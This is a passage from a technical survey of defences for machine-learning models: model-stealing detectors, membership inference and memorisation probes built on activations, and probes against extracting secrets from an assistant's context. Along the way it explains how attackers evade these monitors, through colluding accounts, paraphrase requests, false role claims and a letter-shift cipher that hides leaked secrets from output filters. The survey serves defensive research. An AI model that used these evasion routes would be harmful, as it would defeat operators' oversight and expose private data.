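Here Fₗ(x) is the layer's activations for the query, Fₗ(aⱼ) is its activations for the anchor, and the bars mean straight-line distance. Joining the distances gives a vector of K × L numbers. For VGG19, a standard image classifier, Yao and colleagues used K = 100 anchors per class and L = 5 layers, so each query becomes 500 numbers. For their other three models, they used 20 anchors per class, which gives 100 numbers.

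A small example has two queries, two anchors and two layers, each layer producing only two numbers. The model labels both queries "aeroplane", so the detector compares them with the same anchors.

| Image | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Anchor 2 | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Ordinary query | (1, 1) | (2.5, 2) |
| Stealing query | (4, 4) | (6, 5) |

The ordinary query is 1 away from both anchors at layer 1 and 0.5 away from both at layer 2, so its vector is (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5). For the stealing query, the distance to the first anchor at layer 1 is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Calculating the other three distances the same way gives the vector (5, 3.6, 5, 4.2).

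A small neural network then classifies each vector as "attack" or "harmless". To train it, Yao and colleagues used the model's own training images as the harmless examples and images from another public dataset, rather than real attack queries, as the attack examples.

FDINet collects a batch of queries from one account and computes the share that the network classified as attacks. It raises an alarm if this share exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets three standard deviations above the average for harmless validation data. For example, if the network flags 42 of 50 queries, the share is 0.84, which exceeds the threshold of 0.77 that Yao and colleagues used for traffic signs.

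This vote requires only a running count for each account, so the operator has to store the anchors' activations but not the users'.

### Detection rates by attack

Yao and colleagues ran all six attacks against four models with different architectures: VGG19 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), MobileNetV2 for German traffic signs (GTSRB), DenseNet121 for celebrity faces (CelebA) and ResNet50 for skin lesions. Each attack sent 50,000 queries. The table gives the percentage of 50-query attack batches that FDINet detected.

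| Attack | Images | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBA | adversarial | 89.9 | 90.3 | 96.6 | 92.8 |
| T-RND | adversarial | 93.1 | 90.4 | 97.1 | 93.2 |
| Knockoff | natural | 80.3 | 100 | 83.9 | 88.7 |
| ActiveThief | natural | 82.0 | 95.6 | 97.1 | 89.9 |
| DFME | synthetic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| DaST | synthetic | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 97.4 |

The reported "detection accuracy" behaves like a true positive rate, since a competing detector that never raised an alarm scored 0.

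FDINet detected attacks that use synthetic images most easily. With batches of 500 queries, it caught every DFME and DaST batch on all four datasets. The lowest reported rate was for Knockoff on CIFAR-10, which Yao and colleagues attribute to a partial overlap between CIFAR-10 and the attacker's image collection, CINIC-10. This is a problem for FDINet because images that resemble the training data are also useful to an attacker. The Knockoff copy had the right class among its top three guesses 97.2% of the time. The DaST copy reached only 35.2%, close to the 30% expected from random guessing among ten classes, so catching it prevented little. But the DFME copy reached 97.0%, so some of the attacks that FDINet catches easily are serious.

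Larger batches didn't always improve detection. At 500 queries, the detection rate for ActiveThief on skin lesions fell from 89.9% to 80%, and for JBA on traffic signs from 90.3% to 88%. If every query in an attack had the same independent chance of being flagged, a batch of 500 would pass the threshold either almost always or almost never. A rate of 80% therefore suggests that about a fifth of the batches were different from the rest. For JBA, the missed batches could be early ones, whose images are still close to the real images the thief started with.

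The abstract also reports an average confidence of 96.08% from 50 queries on GTSRB. This is the average share of attack queries that the network flagged, not a detection rate. On the same dataset, the average for harmless clients was as high as 44.2%, so the network would be a very poor detector of single queries. Voting over 50 queries makes up for this, because the network has to flag 39 of them to pass the 0.77 threshold, and a harmless client with an average of 22 is very unlikely to reach that number.

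FDINet raised false alarms on 1.7–4.1% of harmless 50-query batches on CIFAR-10 and on at most 0.3% on the other datasets. At 4.1%, a customer who sends 5,000 harmless images, or 100 batches, would trigger about four false alarms. FDINet raised none with batches of 500, but judging by the rounded percentages, the test appears to have used about 100 such batches. Zero alarms in 100 batches only rules out false-alarm rates above about 3% with 95% confidence.

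Yao and colleagues also tested two earlier detectors, PRADA and SEAT, which look for patterns across an account's queries. At 50 queries, PRADA detected nothing, and SEAT never detected more than 43% of an attack's batches. At 500 queries, PRADA detected 97–100% on adversarial examples, compared with 87–96% for FDINet, but PRADA's false positive rate was 36% on CIFAR-10 and 1–9% elsewhere. PRADA caught at most 39% of the other attacks. FDINet still caught most attacks by people who knew how it worked, but it became much weaker against some that used natural images.

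### Accounts that work together

A thief can try to avoid the vote by spreading queries over many accounts. Yao and colleagues noticed that queries from the same attack have similar distance vectors, so they added a second test that compares accounts in pairs. If a t-test finds no significant difference between two accounts' vectors (p above 0.05), the operator treats the accounts as colluding.

In a simulation with 100 accounts, of which 2 to 20 were colluding, this test was more than 91% accurate for every attack. However, a test that never flagged any pair of accounts would be 96% accurate with 20 colluders, because only 190 of the 4,950 pairs would be colluding. The paper's formula could also mean that Yao and colleagues counted only pairs of colluders, in which case the figure doesn't measure how often the test flags innocent users.

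The test also labels accounts as colluding when it finds no significant difference between them. A t-test seldom finds one when each account has sent only a few queries, so unrelated accounts would look like partners. Yao and colleagues reduce this risk by first removing accounts that the main detector classifies as harmless, but that step also needs enough queries per account. Each account in their simulation sent 50,000 queries, far more than a thief with many accounts would need to send from any one of them.

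### Another test on synthetic images

*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) tested FDINet on two other attacks that use synthetic images, DisGUIDE and MAZE, again with a CIFAR-10 model. FDINet flagged every DisGUIDE query but only 54.5% of MAZE queries, and it also flagged 53% of harmless images. Its AUC on MAZE was 0.488, which is no better than chance.

The false positive rate understates how well FDINet detected DisGUIDE. Schwarzer and colleagues scored each query separately, so FDINet couldn't benefit from voting, and its AUC of 0.988 means a higher threshold would have removed most of the false alarms. Voting and a higher threshold wouldn't help against MAZE, because FDINet flagged harmless images almost as often as attack queries. MAZE trains a generator, as DFME does, so FDINet's success against one such attack doesn't guarantee success against another. The test was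 small, with 200 attack queries, 200 harmless ones and a single run. Schwarzer and colleagues invented a rival method, and may not have tuned FDINet as carefully as its inventors did.

The rival method, FlowGuard, doesn't use the classifier's activations. It estimates how likely each image would be to appear among legitimate ones, and it caught 96.5% of MAZE queries with a false positive rate of 17%. That rate is still far too high for blocking individual queries, but the result suggests that an operator may not need the classifier's inner layers to recognise synthetic images.

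### Honest users with unusual images

FDINet needs the training data, which is a minor problem for an operator who trained the model. The choice of "attack" examples is a bigger problem. Yao and colleagues took them from BCN20000, a collection of images from a hospital in Barcelona, for the skin-lesion model, and from a Chinese traffic-sign dataset for the German traffic-sign model. This in effect trained the skin-lesion detector to treat images from another hospital as a sign of theft, so a dermatologist in Barcelona who used the service honestly would probably set it off.

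The same choice made some attacks easier to detect, because in three of the four tasks the detector's "attack" examples came from the same dataset as the images that Knockoff and ActiveThief later sent, although no image appeared in both sets. In the face task, they came from different datasets, and FDINet still caught 83.9% of Knockoff batches and 97.1% of ActiveThief batches. The results on adversarial and synthetic images are also fair evidence that FDINet can recognise attacks it wasn't trained on. The evidence on false alarms is weaker because the harmless queries resembled the training data.

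Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, state the underlying assumption that honest users' queries are, overall, more similar to the training data than thieves' queries are. They also tested a detector on honest users whose queries fit this assumption less well. Like the HiddenLayer method, their detector measures the Fréchet distance between an account's queries and the training data within each class, but uses only the most recent queries. Before measuring this distance, it moves each query's features partway towards the centres of the classes the model predicts as likely, to allow for harmless differences in background or resolution.

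In the table, the thief queries a model for handwritten digits (MNIST) with pictures of clothing, or a CIFAR-10 model with photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Some honest users send USPS digits, which are smaller and noisier than MNIST's, or photographs from STL-10, a different collection with the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. The threshold lets 95% of honest queries through.

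| Model | Honest users' images | Stealing queries missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 0% | 1.000 |
| MNIST | USPS, ten digits | 2.0% | 0.995 |
| MNIST | USPS, three digits | 5.8% | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.03% | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, nine classes | 5.7% | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, three classes | 3.0% | 0.994 |

Unusual images from honest users make D-ADD only slightly worse at detecting stealing. A simpler detector that flags low-confidence predictions missed about 57% of stealing queries when honest users sent USPS or STL-10 images. Sixteen queries per account were enough for D-ADD in these tests, perhaps because every window is the same size and so has a similar estimation error. These results provide some of the public evidence that the HiddenLayer patent lacks. However, D-ADD's false positive rate is 5% by design, which is high for a large service.

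The honest users in this test sent digits to a digit model and familiar objects to an object model. Mei and colleagues removed the monkey images from STL-10 because CIFAR-10 has no monkey class. But real customers also send pictures of things a model never learned to recognise, and those customers may be much harder to tell from people trying to steal the model.

The opposite problem is a thief who has the right kind of images but may still gain from stealing a model. A hospital, for example, might have thousands of scans without diagnoses, and a model's answers would supply the missing labels. Mei and colleagues argue that someone with enough of the right images could train a comparable model without stealing one, but that isn't always true when the images lack labels.

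### Why language models are harder

Yao and colleagues believe FDINet would transfer to language models, but they did not test it. This is doubtful because a general-purpose language model has learned from text on almost every subject, so a thief has little need to ask about anything unusual. Prompts also lack class labels, which is already a problem for the HiddenLayer method and would leave FDINet without a way to choose anchors.

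Model-stealing queries can look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three AI companies that together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Many honest customers might send the same prompt, but this one was suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

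Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, found that two text-based detectors could recognise an attack that builds its queries from templates and follow-up questions. When the attacker instead took questions from a fixed pool of public datasets and chat logs, the detectors could barely distinguish them from ordinary traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested whether stealing queries can be detected as out-of-distribution text. On individual queries, two standard methods for finding unusual text had AUCs of 0.495, which is no better than chance, and 0.701, which is weak.

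No published detector appears to use a language model's own hidden states to recognise stealing. Liu and colleagues obtained much better results by comparing large groups of queries, but used vectors from a separate sentence encoder. Anthropic mentions classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" of traffic, but doesn't say whether any use activations. CAP, a 2026 defence that Liu and colleagues included in their comparison, may come closest. Like B4B, it scores how wide a range a user's queries cover, and it also alters the model's outputs. When Liu and colleagues used its score only for detection, it caught 21.4% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1.9%. Khilar (2026) lists features from the target model among the signals left untested in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*.

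Hidden states might still be useful, because they may distinguish tasks more finely than a small sentence encoder does. For example, a probe might detect requests to write down the reasoning behind a finished answer, like those Anthropic saw in one of the campaigns. Honest users make such requests too, so the operator would have to look at many queries together.

Khilar proves a limit on detection that holds whatever features a monitor uses. Suppose that in one week out of ten, a group of honest users sends queries with the same distribution as the thief's. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate can then catch the thief at most 10% of the time. The proof covers monitors that read only the queries, but it also applies to those that read hidden states, because the model computes hidden states from the queries. The thief's queries are most likely to match honest ones when the thief resells access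 to the model and collects the answers to real customers' requests.

Honest customers can also look like thieves even when no reselling is involved. Khilar simulated groups of harmless accounts working through a standard set of maths problems, as a company might to evaluate a model before buying access. A text-based monitor raised an alarm in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as it did for distillation. A hidden-state monitor would face the same difficulty, because evaluators and thieves can send identical questions and differ only in what they do with the answers.

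## Signs in the hidden states that a text was in the training data

Hidden states may be better at showing whether a model was trained on a particular text than at distinguishing attackers from legitimate users. Some researchers give a model a text and use its activations to decide whether the text was in the training data. Others monitor the activations token by token as the model generates text, and try to detect when it is reproducing memorised text.

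### Three ways to turn activations into a membership score

Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *LUMIA*, use the simplest method. They run a text through the model and average each layer's activations over all the tokens, which gives one vector per layer. They then train a small classifier for each layer on texts known to be members (in the training data) or non-members, and report the layer with the highest AUC. They call these classifiers linear probes but implement them as small neural networks.

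Averaging hides how the activations change from one token to the next. Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Breadcrumbs*, keep some of this information in a method called memTrace. For each token *t* and layer *i*, they measure how far the next layer moves the vector:

movement = ‖hᵢ₊₁(t) − hᵢ(t)‖

Because each layer adds an adjustment to the running total, this is the length of the adjustment. They also measure attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. For example, they record whether a layer spreads its attention evenly or concentrates it on one token, and how far back it reaches. A third group of measurements covers the model's confidence in the next token. They summarise all of these across the text with averages, extremes and standard deviations, and use the results to train a random forest, a large set of decision trees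 that vote. One of the clearest differences was that confidence varied more from token to token in members than in non-members.

The third method, NART, appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2026. Tan, Luan and colleagues, in *Was My Data Used for Training?*, cut a text into pieces of 128 tokens, put each piece into a prompt asking the model to continue or analyse it, and record the last token's activations at every layer. They train a network to convert these activations into a shorter vector, using three texts at a time: an anchor *a*, a text *p* with the same membership status, and a text *n* with the opposite status. With *d* for the distance between two of the short vectors, the training loss is

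loss = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 1, 0)

If *p* is 0.4 away from the anchor and *n* is 0.9 away, the loss is 0.5. The loss reaches zero once *n* is at least 1 farther from the anchor than *p*, so members end up near other members. NART gives a new piece the label of the closest of 100 labelled examples. For a long text, it takes a vote over the labels of the pieces.

### Results on known training data

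Most of the tests use the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection with a published division into training and held-out parts. The Pythia and GPT-Neo models were trained on the training part, so researchers know which texts are members. MIMIR is a benchmark of texts sampled from both parts and grouped by source, such as Wikipedia or PubMed. DCLM-1B is a small model with its own published training data. In the last row of the table, Tan and colleagues trained existing models further on new texts (fine-tuning) and used those texts as the members.

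| Method | Model | Texts | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMIA | Pythia-12B | MIMIR, seven sources | 0.57–0.77 | not reported |
| memTrace | seven models, up to 7 billion parameters | MIMIR, four sources | 0.59–0.90 | not reported |
| NART | Pythia-12B | the Pile | 0.92–0.93 | 19–20% |
| NART | Pythia-12B | MIMIR | 0.93–0.97 | 30–36% |
| NART | DCLM-1B | DCLM | 0.94–0.99 | 15–44% |
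| NART | three fine-tuned models | new Wikipedia pages and research papers | 0.99–1.00 | 93–99% |

The ranges for NART cover three ways of summarising the activations. On the Pile, NART misses four out of five members at a 1% false positive rate, even with an AUC above 0.9. This figure is rough because the split that Tan and colleagues describe leaves about 250 non-members for each test, so 1% is two or three texts.

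All three methods usually beat attacks that use only the model's outputs, but by very different amounts. On MIMIR's Wikipedia texts, guessing membership from Pythia-12B's error had an AUC of 0.516, and LUMIA reached 0.570. Comparing the error with a second model's scored slightly higher than LUMIA, at 0.578. memTrace scored 0.86 or more on the Wikipedia texts with every model except the smallest, while output-based attacks stayed between 0.47 and 0.54. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, which both teams tested, LUMIA scored 0.584 and memTrace 0.86.

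LUMIA's AUC scores near 0.57 may be slightly too high because Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report the best layer's score. They test on 200 members and 200 non-members, and with that few texts a useless probe's AUC typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03. Pythia-12B has 36 layers. If 36 useless probes were independent, the best of them would score about 0.56 on average. The real inflation should be smaller because neighbouring layers are similar and the results average three runs. Even so, 0.57 is weak evidence that the activations reveal whether a text was in the training data.

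### Why activations added little in 2019

An earlier result makes the high scores more surprising. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2019), Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr attacked classifiers for images and tables of records. They found that simply extending output-based membership inference to the activations was ineffective. They did better with gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to reduce the error on a record. Training repeatedly reduces the error on members, so their gradients tend to look different from those of new records.

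Language models give an attacker more information than those classifiers did, because they make a prediction at every token rather than one per record. The usual output-based attacks reduce these predictions to one number, such as the average error, which leaves more information for an activation-based method to find.

In 2019, the output-based attack and its extension both learned from labelled records. LUMIA and memTrace also train classifiers, but most of the output-based attacks they beat are fixed formulas that learn nothing from the benchmark. A trained classifier can exploit any difference between the two sets of texts, so some of the apparent advantage of activations may come from training a classifier rather than from the activations themselves.

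An operator could also use gradients, but computing them takes a backward pass through the model for every query, whereas the activations are already available.

### Benchmarks in which members are easy to spot

In several popular benchmarks, the members (texts in the training data) were published before a certain date and the non-members after it. A classifier can then do well by using clues such as a recent year or a new politician's name. *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) showed that a classifier that only counts words, and never uses the language model, can separate members from non-members in such benchmarks. The paper recommends deciding at random which texts go into the training data, so that the two groups don't differ in any other systematic way.

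Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report their results beside those of similar text-only methods by Das, Zhang and Tramèr.

| Benchmark, split by date | AUC from the text alone | AUC of LUMIA |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.987 | 0.99 |
| Gutenberg books | 0.964 | 0.98 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | 0.799 | 0.93 |
| arXiv papers, one month | 0.684 | 0.93 |

In the first two rows, a method that doesn't use the model can score almost as high as LUMIA. The larger gaps in the last two rows are not good evidence of memory either, because activations contain far more information about a text than a simple word-based method uses. LUMIA needed only early layers (around 3 to 5) on these benchmarks, but deeper ones on MIMIR. This would make sense if dates and topics are easier to read from the activations than traces of training are.

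MIMIR avoids the date problem, but some versions introduce another by filtering out non-members that share many short word sequences with the training data. LUMIA's AUC on PubMed texts is 0.58 when the filter allows a lot of overlap, but 0.90 or more when it keeps only non-members that share fewer than 20% of their seven-word sequences. The model and its training data are the same in both tests. The score rises because the remaining non-members are less like anything in the training data.

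Similar problems may affect the tests on images. For LLaVA-OneVision, a model that takes images and text, LUMIA's AUC was 0.99 on school science questions but about 0.6 on photograph captions. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues checked for differences between members and non-members by comparing the images' brightness patterns and structure, which would not reveal differences in the questions' wording.

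memTrace has a more serious problem. One of the seven models that Makhija and colleagues tested, LLaMA-7B, wasn't trained on the Pile. Meta used its own mixture of web pages, code, Wikipedia and other sources, and took only some books from the Pile. The Pile's division into training and held-out texts therefore says almost nothing about which Wikipedia articles or forum discussions LLaMA has seen. A method that detects memory should score about 0.5 on them. memTrace scored 0.90 on Wikipedia, 0.85 on Hacker News, 0.80 on PubMed and 0.78 on GitHub. On three of the four sources, this was its highest score for any model.

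memTrace is most likely responding to some difference between the two sets of texts, or in how the researchers processed them. Length is one possibility, because it affects measures such as how far back attention reaches. Makhija and colleagues don't report a text-only test. Their average AUC of 0.85 should not count as evidence of membership until someone explains the LLaMA result.

### The strongest test and its puzzles

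Tan and colleagues designed their main experiment to avoid these problems. They collected Wikipedia pages, news stories and research papers published after the models' training had ended, fine-tuned the models on a random selection of them, and used the rest as non-members. They also ran three "blind" attacks that used only the texts' dates, word counts and rare words. The AUCs were between 0.489 and 0.526, so the two groups look alike.

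This is the kind of random assignment that Meeus, Shilov and colleagues ask for, and it is the best evidence that activations can reveal membership. This evidence covers only the fine-tuned models, which were trained on each member three or four times shortly before the test. Tan and colleagues didn't run the blind attacks on the Pile, MIMIR or DCLM texts, where NART also detected far fewer members at a 1% false positive rate.

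Some of the fine-tuning results are still hard to explain. For LLaMA3-8B and the Wikipedia pages, guessing from the model's error had an AUC of only 0.521, so fine-tuning had apparently made the members barely easier to predict. Yet NART reached 0.998 on the same pages, 0.993 with activations from the first layer alone, and 0.995 after GPT-4o had paraphrased every page. Tan and colleagues suggest that NART responds to a text's meaning more than its exact words. But memTrace's classifier for Pythia-1B recognised only 14.6% of Wikipedia members after a program replaced about 15% of their words.

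The researchers could check what NART detects by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the texts they had left out of the first. Every member for one copy would then be a non-member for the other. NART's scores should reverse if it detects whether a text was used in training, and stay much the same if it detects something about the texts themselves.

NART's performance also depends heavily on the type of text. When Tan and colleagues trained it on Wikipedia pages and research papers and tested it on news, its AUC for GPT2-xl fell from about 0.98 to 0.71, and it caught only 21% of members at a 5% false positive rate. Mislabelling 5% of its training examples lowered its detection rate for Mistral-7B on Wikipedia pages from 99.7% to 68.6% at the same false positive rate.

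### An operator can look up the training data

Membership inference is useful to outsiders, such as an author who suspects that a company trained on their book. Operators who kept their training data can build a search index and look up whether a text is in it, with no false positives for exact matches. The same data gives them as many correctly labelled examples as they want for training a membership probe, but they have little need for one because they can look texts up directly.

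A membership probe would be a poor way to detect privacy attacks. Suppose 1% of a million queries contain a passage from the training data, and a probe detects 20% of these at a 1% false positive rate, roughly NART's result on the Pile. It would flag 2,000 queries that contain training text and 9,900 that don't. Only 17% of the flagged queries would contain training text, and most of those would come from people quoting something for ordinary reasons.

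An index of the training data can't show whether the model memorised a text. A model may retain almost nothing of a news story it was trained on once, but be able to reproduce a licence that appeared thousands of times. An attacker can only extract what the model has retained, so measuring memorisation is more useful to an operator than checking whether a text was in the training data.

### One number that marks memorised text

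Slonski found that a single activation in the tenth layer of Pythia 1B could separate memorised tokens from others with 99% accuracy. Slonski started with 100 passages that the model predicted almost perfectly, including speeches, Bible verses, licences and song lyrics, and matched each with a similar unmemorised passage. Slonski then labelled the tokens by hand, leaving out parts of the famous passages that the model didn't know. When a word was split into several tokens, only the last one counted, because finishing a word is a different task from recalling a passage. The resulting dataset had 10,000 tokens, half of them memorised, with at most 100 from any one passage.

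Slonski then ranked every activation in the model by Cohen's *d*, which measures the gap between two groups' averages in units of their typical spread:

d = (mean of memorised − mean of others) / pooled standard deviation

For two bell curves of the same width, the best threshold classifies 69% of tokens correctly when *d* is 1, the level Slonski counts as effective separation. Classifying 99% correctly would take a *d* of about 4.7. That is a very clear separation for one number, although the tokens come from only about 200 passages and one small model.

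Training probes required many more labels than anyone could produce by hand, so Slonski labelled tokens using a different value from the same layer, one that had proved more reliable in further tests. Slonski ran about 400 million tokens of general text through the model and kept sequences of at least ten tokens in which this value stayed on one side of a threshold. This produced a million tokens labelled memorised and a million labelled not memorised.

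Probes trained on these labels were 99.9% accurate on held-out text, but unclear cases had already been removed, and this figure partly measures how well the probes can reproduce the number used to assign the labels. Accuracy on the matched passages, which is more informative, was also close to 100%.

An apparent sign of memorisation may instead reflect high confidence. A model usually predicts the next token with high confidence when it recites a memorised speech, but also when it copies text from the prompt or finishes a common phrase. Slonski also found a number in the residual stream that tracks this general certainty. To avoid choosing a source of labels that also tracked certainty, Slonski tested candidates on repeated text, factual answers and simple patterns, all labelled as not memorised.

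The probes still made predictable mistakes. They marked phrases like "Click here to" and standard legal disclaimers as memorised, although the model often predicted the rest of the sentence badly. When Slonski put five famous speeches before an unfamiliar one, the last layer's memorisation score for the unfamiliar speech's opening words also rose, from 0 to 25 out of 100. An honest user who pastes in classic speeches and then their own draft could therefore raise the score without extracting anything.

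By contrast, when Slonski replaced words in a memorised speech with synonyms and put five other reworded versions before it, the probe's score fell from 98.6 to 4.2. The model still predicted the speech better than unfamiliar text treated the same way. Its average error was equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 28%, compared with 18% for the unfamiliar text. An attacker who asks for a loose paraphrase might therefore recover some memorised content while the probe's score stays low.

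### Labelling memorised tokens with a second model

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, get their labels by comparing the model with a second one that has had less exposure to the texts in question, such as an early checkpoint from the same training run. For each token, they compute

ω = log(probability from the model) − log(probability from the second model)

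Suppose the main model has memorised someone's phone number. Both models might give the word "is" in "her number is" a probability of about 95%, so ω is close to 0. The main model might then give the correct next digit a probability of 90%, while the second model gives it 10%, which is no better than guessing. For that digit, ω is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. So ω is high for the private digits but not for the ordinary grammar around them.

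In a well-controlled test that compared models trained with and without particular sequences, ω identified the tokens whose probability had risen most because of the training, with an AUC of 0.99. In a second test, ω computed from Pythia-2.8B predicted which tokens Pythia-6.9B had gained most from seeing, with an AUC of 0.95. The model's confidence scored only 0.48 on this second test, so confidence alone is a poor guide to what a model has learned from a particular text.

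The second model is needed only during preparation. Zhang and colleagues use ω to find directions in the activations that respond strongly to high-ω tokens and weakly to the rest, and a live monitor checks only those directions. With eight directions, these probes separated memorised sequences from others with an AUC of 0.929 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.811 in Qwen3-0.6B. With four, the figures were 0.899 and 0.783. These are good results for a monitor that needs little compute, but noticeably weaker than those for ω itself. Zhang and colleagues report no detection rate at a low false positive rate.

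### Suppressing memorised text

Zhang and colleagues built the probes to prevent leaks rather than to raise alarms. Each probe direction *u* is paired with a correction direction *v*. In the basic version, the system changes a token's activation *h* whenever the size of *u·h* exceeds a threshold:

new h = h − β(u·h)v

The constant β sets the strength of the correction. On text that Pythia-6.9B had memorised, a variant of this correction cut exact reproduction from 89% to 7%. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.5 to 29.2.

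A test on personal data shows the trade-off more clearly. Zhang and colleagues invented 100 customer records, each with an email address, phone number and account number, and mixed them into maths problems used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B. They tried to extract the records and measured how well the model still solved maths problems. In the "two in a row" setting, the correction starts only when two consecutive tokens exceed the threshold.

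| Copies of each record | Correction | Full records extracted | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 77% | 61% |
| 3 | weak | 59% | 55% |
| 3 | strong | 1% | 22% |
| 3 | strong, two in a row | 35% | 47% |
| 8 | none | 100% | 60% |
| 8 | strong | 84% | 47% |
| 8 | strong, two in a row | 100% | 57% |

With three copies, the strong correction protects almost every record but ruins the model for its intended use. With eight, it damages the model and still leaves most records exposed. So the method does worst on the records the model saw most often, which are presumably the easiest for an attacker to find.

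The same threshold would go off far too often if an operator used it only as an alarm and left the model's answers alone. In Pythia-2.8B, the system intervened at least once in 97% of memorised sequences and 78% of ordinary ones. In the maths model, it intervened in every sequence of both kinds. This is largely because Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold meant to let through 90% of ordinary tokens. If false alarms were independent, a 10% rate per token would trigger at least one in 98.5% of harmless 40-token answers. Requiring three tokens in a row lowered the figures for Pythia to 85% and 32%, which is still useless for alerting an analyst. Scoring the answer as a whole would probably work better.

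The false-alarm rate also changes with the kind of text. A threshold set to fire on 10% of tokens in the Pile fired on 12.7% in chat instructions and 3.8% in answers full of numbers. If phone numbers and account numbers follow the same pattern, the threshold would be least sensitive to them, and they are what an operator most needs to detect.

Suppressing exact copies doesn't always remove the content. In one test on Pythia-2.8B, a weak correction reduced exact reproduction from 54% to 25% of sequences, but the share of answers that were similar in meaning but not exact copies rose from 31% to 36%. Output filters that look for verbatim copies would also miss these answers.

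### Real and invented personal details

When an attacker asks a model for a named person's phone number, the model may well make one up. An invented number can still cause trouble, but it doesn't reveal the real one. *PrivacyXray* (2025) describes a detector that uses the model's internal states to try to tell correct private details from invented ones. Its developers train it on synthetic personal data because nobody can publish a large collection of real private records to check answers against.

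The detector uses four measures. Two are the similarity of hidden states within a layer and from one layer to the next. The other two are the probabilities of individual tokens and of the whole sentence. The idea is that a model's hidden states are more consistent and its predictions more certain when it produces a detail it has learned than when it guesses.

This would help an operator decide which incidents to investigate first. But Slonski's experiments show that certainty has more than one cause. If a user types their own address and asks the model to put it on a letter, the model will be very confident about every token. A model can also be confident but wrong, for example when it gives someone the phone number of a better-known person with the same name. The detector would need tests on both cases before an operator could treat a high score as evidence of a leak.

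The same technique could help attackers who have a model's weights. They could extract many candidate phone numbers and keep only the ones that the detector classifies as real.

### Recall doesn't reveal a motive

A reliable memorisation probe could warn an operator before the user receives the whole answer. It could also detect memorised text that isn't on any list of protected material. However, Slonski's collection of speeches and Bible verses suggests that most of what models memorise is famous and harmless, so most alarms would be triggered by harmless text.

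The operator could narrow them down by adding an ordinary filter that recognises personal details such as addresses. None of these papers tests the combination, but their results suggest how it would behave.

| What happens | Memorisation probe | Personal-details filter |
|---|---|---|
| A user quotes a famous speech | alarm | no alarm |
| The model repeats an address that the user typed | probably no alarm | alarm |
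| The model invents an address | probably no alarm | alarm |
| The model recites a private address from its training data | alarm | alarm |
| The model recites a company's published address | alarm | alarm |

Acting only when both raise an alarm would rule out the first three cases, which are probably much more common than the fourth. The last two would still look the same, because the model recalls a memorised address in both. To tell them apart, the operator has to know whether the address is public. Neither case shows what the user intended, and a probe for intent would have to be trained on examples of extraction attempts, not memorised text.

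## Probes for attempts to extract secrets from a model's context

Secrets in a model's context pose a different problem from memorised training data. The operator usually knows what they are, because they are in the system prompt (the hidden instructions placed before every conversation) or in documents the system has fetched. But the operator often doesn't know whether a particular user is entitled to them. For example, an assistant with access to medical records should give a patient's history to the treating doctor and keep it from almost everyone else.

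### Who may receive what

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, not as secrecy. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what it is and the terms on which people share it.

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, apply this theory to AI assistants. In their main example, an assistant helps an insurance agent process a claim for a hospital visit. It may give the agent the patient's policy details, but not information meant for the patient's doctor. They write the rule as a function of the attribute *a* and the recipient's role ρ:

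ψ(a, ρ) = 1 if that role may receive that attribute, and 0 if not

ψ is 1 when a detail of the patient's earlier medical history goes to the doctor and 0 when it goes to the insurance agent. A filter that searches for medical terms would treat both disclosures alike, so it would either withhold the detail from the doctor or reveal it to the insurance agent.

The rule only works if the system has the user's correct role. Das and Fioretto assume that the assistant is given this role or can infer it. If the assistant relies on what users say about themselves, an insurance agent can claim to be the doctor, and even a perfect detector would let the request through. The operator therefore needs a login or some other check outside the model.

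### A probe for a single message

Das and Fioretto's detector, NeuroFilter, predicts whether a message seeks a detail that its sender may not have. They label a training message 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not the model would have given the detail away, so this is a detector of intent. They run each message through the model, save the last token's activation *a* at every layer, and fit a separate logistic regression for each layer:

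P(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

In use, the monitor computes only the projection score

s = w·a

and raises an alarm if *s* reaches a threshold τ. It can ignore *b*, since adding a constant to every score has the same effect as moving the threshold.

The probe flags an attack after the model has read the message but before it writes anything, so the system can refuse before any information leaks. Checking before the reply also helps against attackers who disguise the answer. In one test, the attacker told the model to shift every letter of its reply three places along the alphabet, which would hide a secret from a filter that searches the output. The probe still detected the requests at all but the earliest layers, though with a smaller margin.

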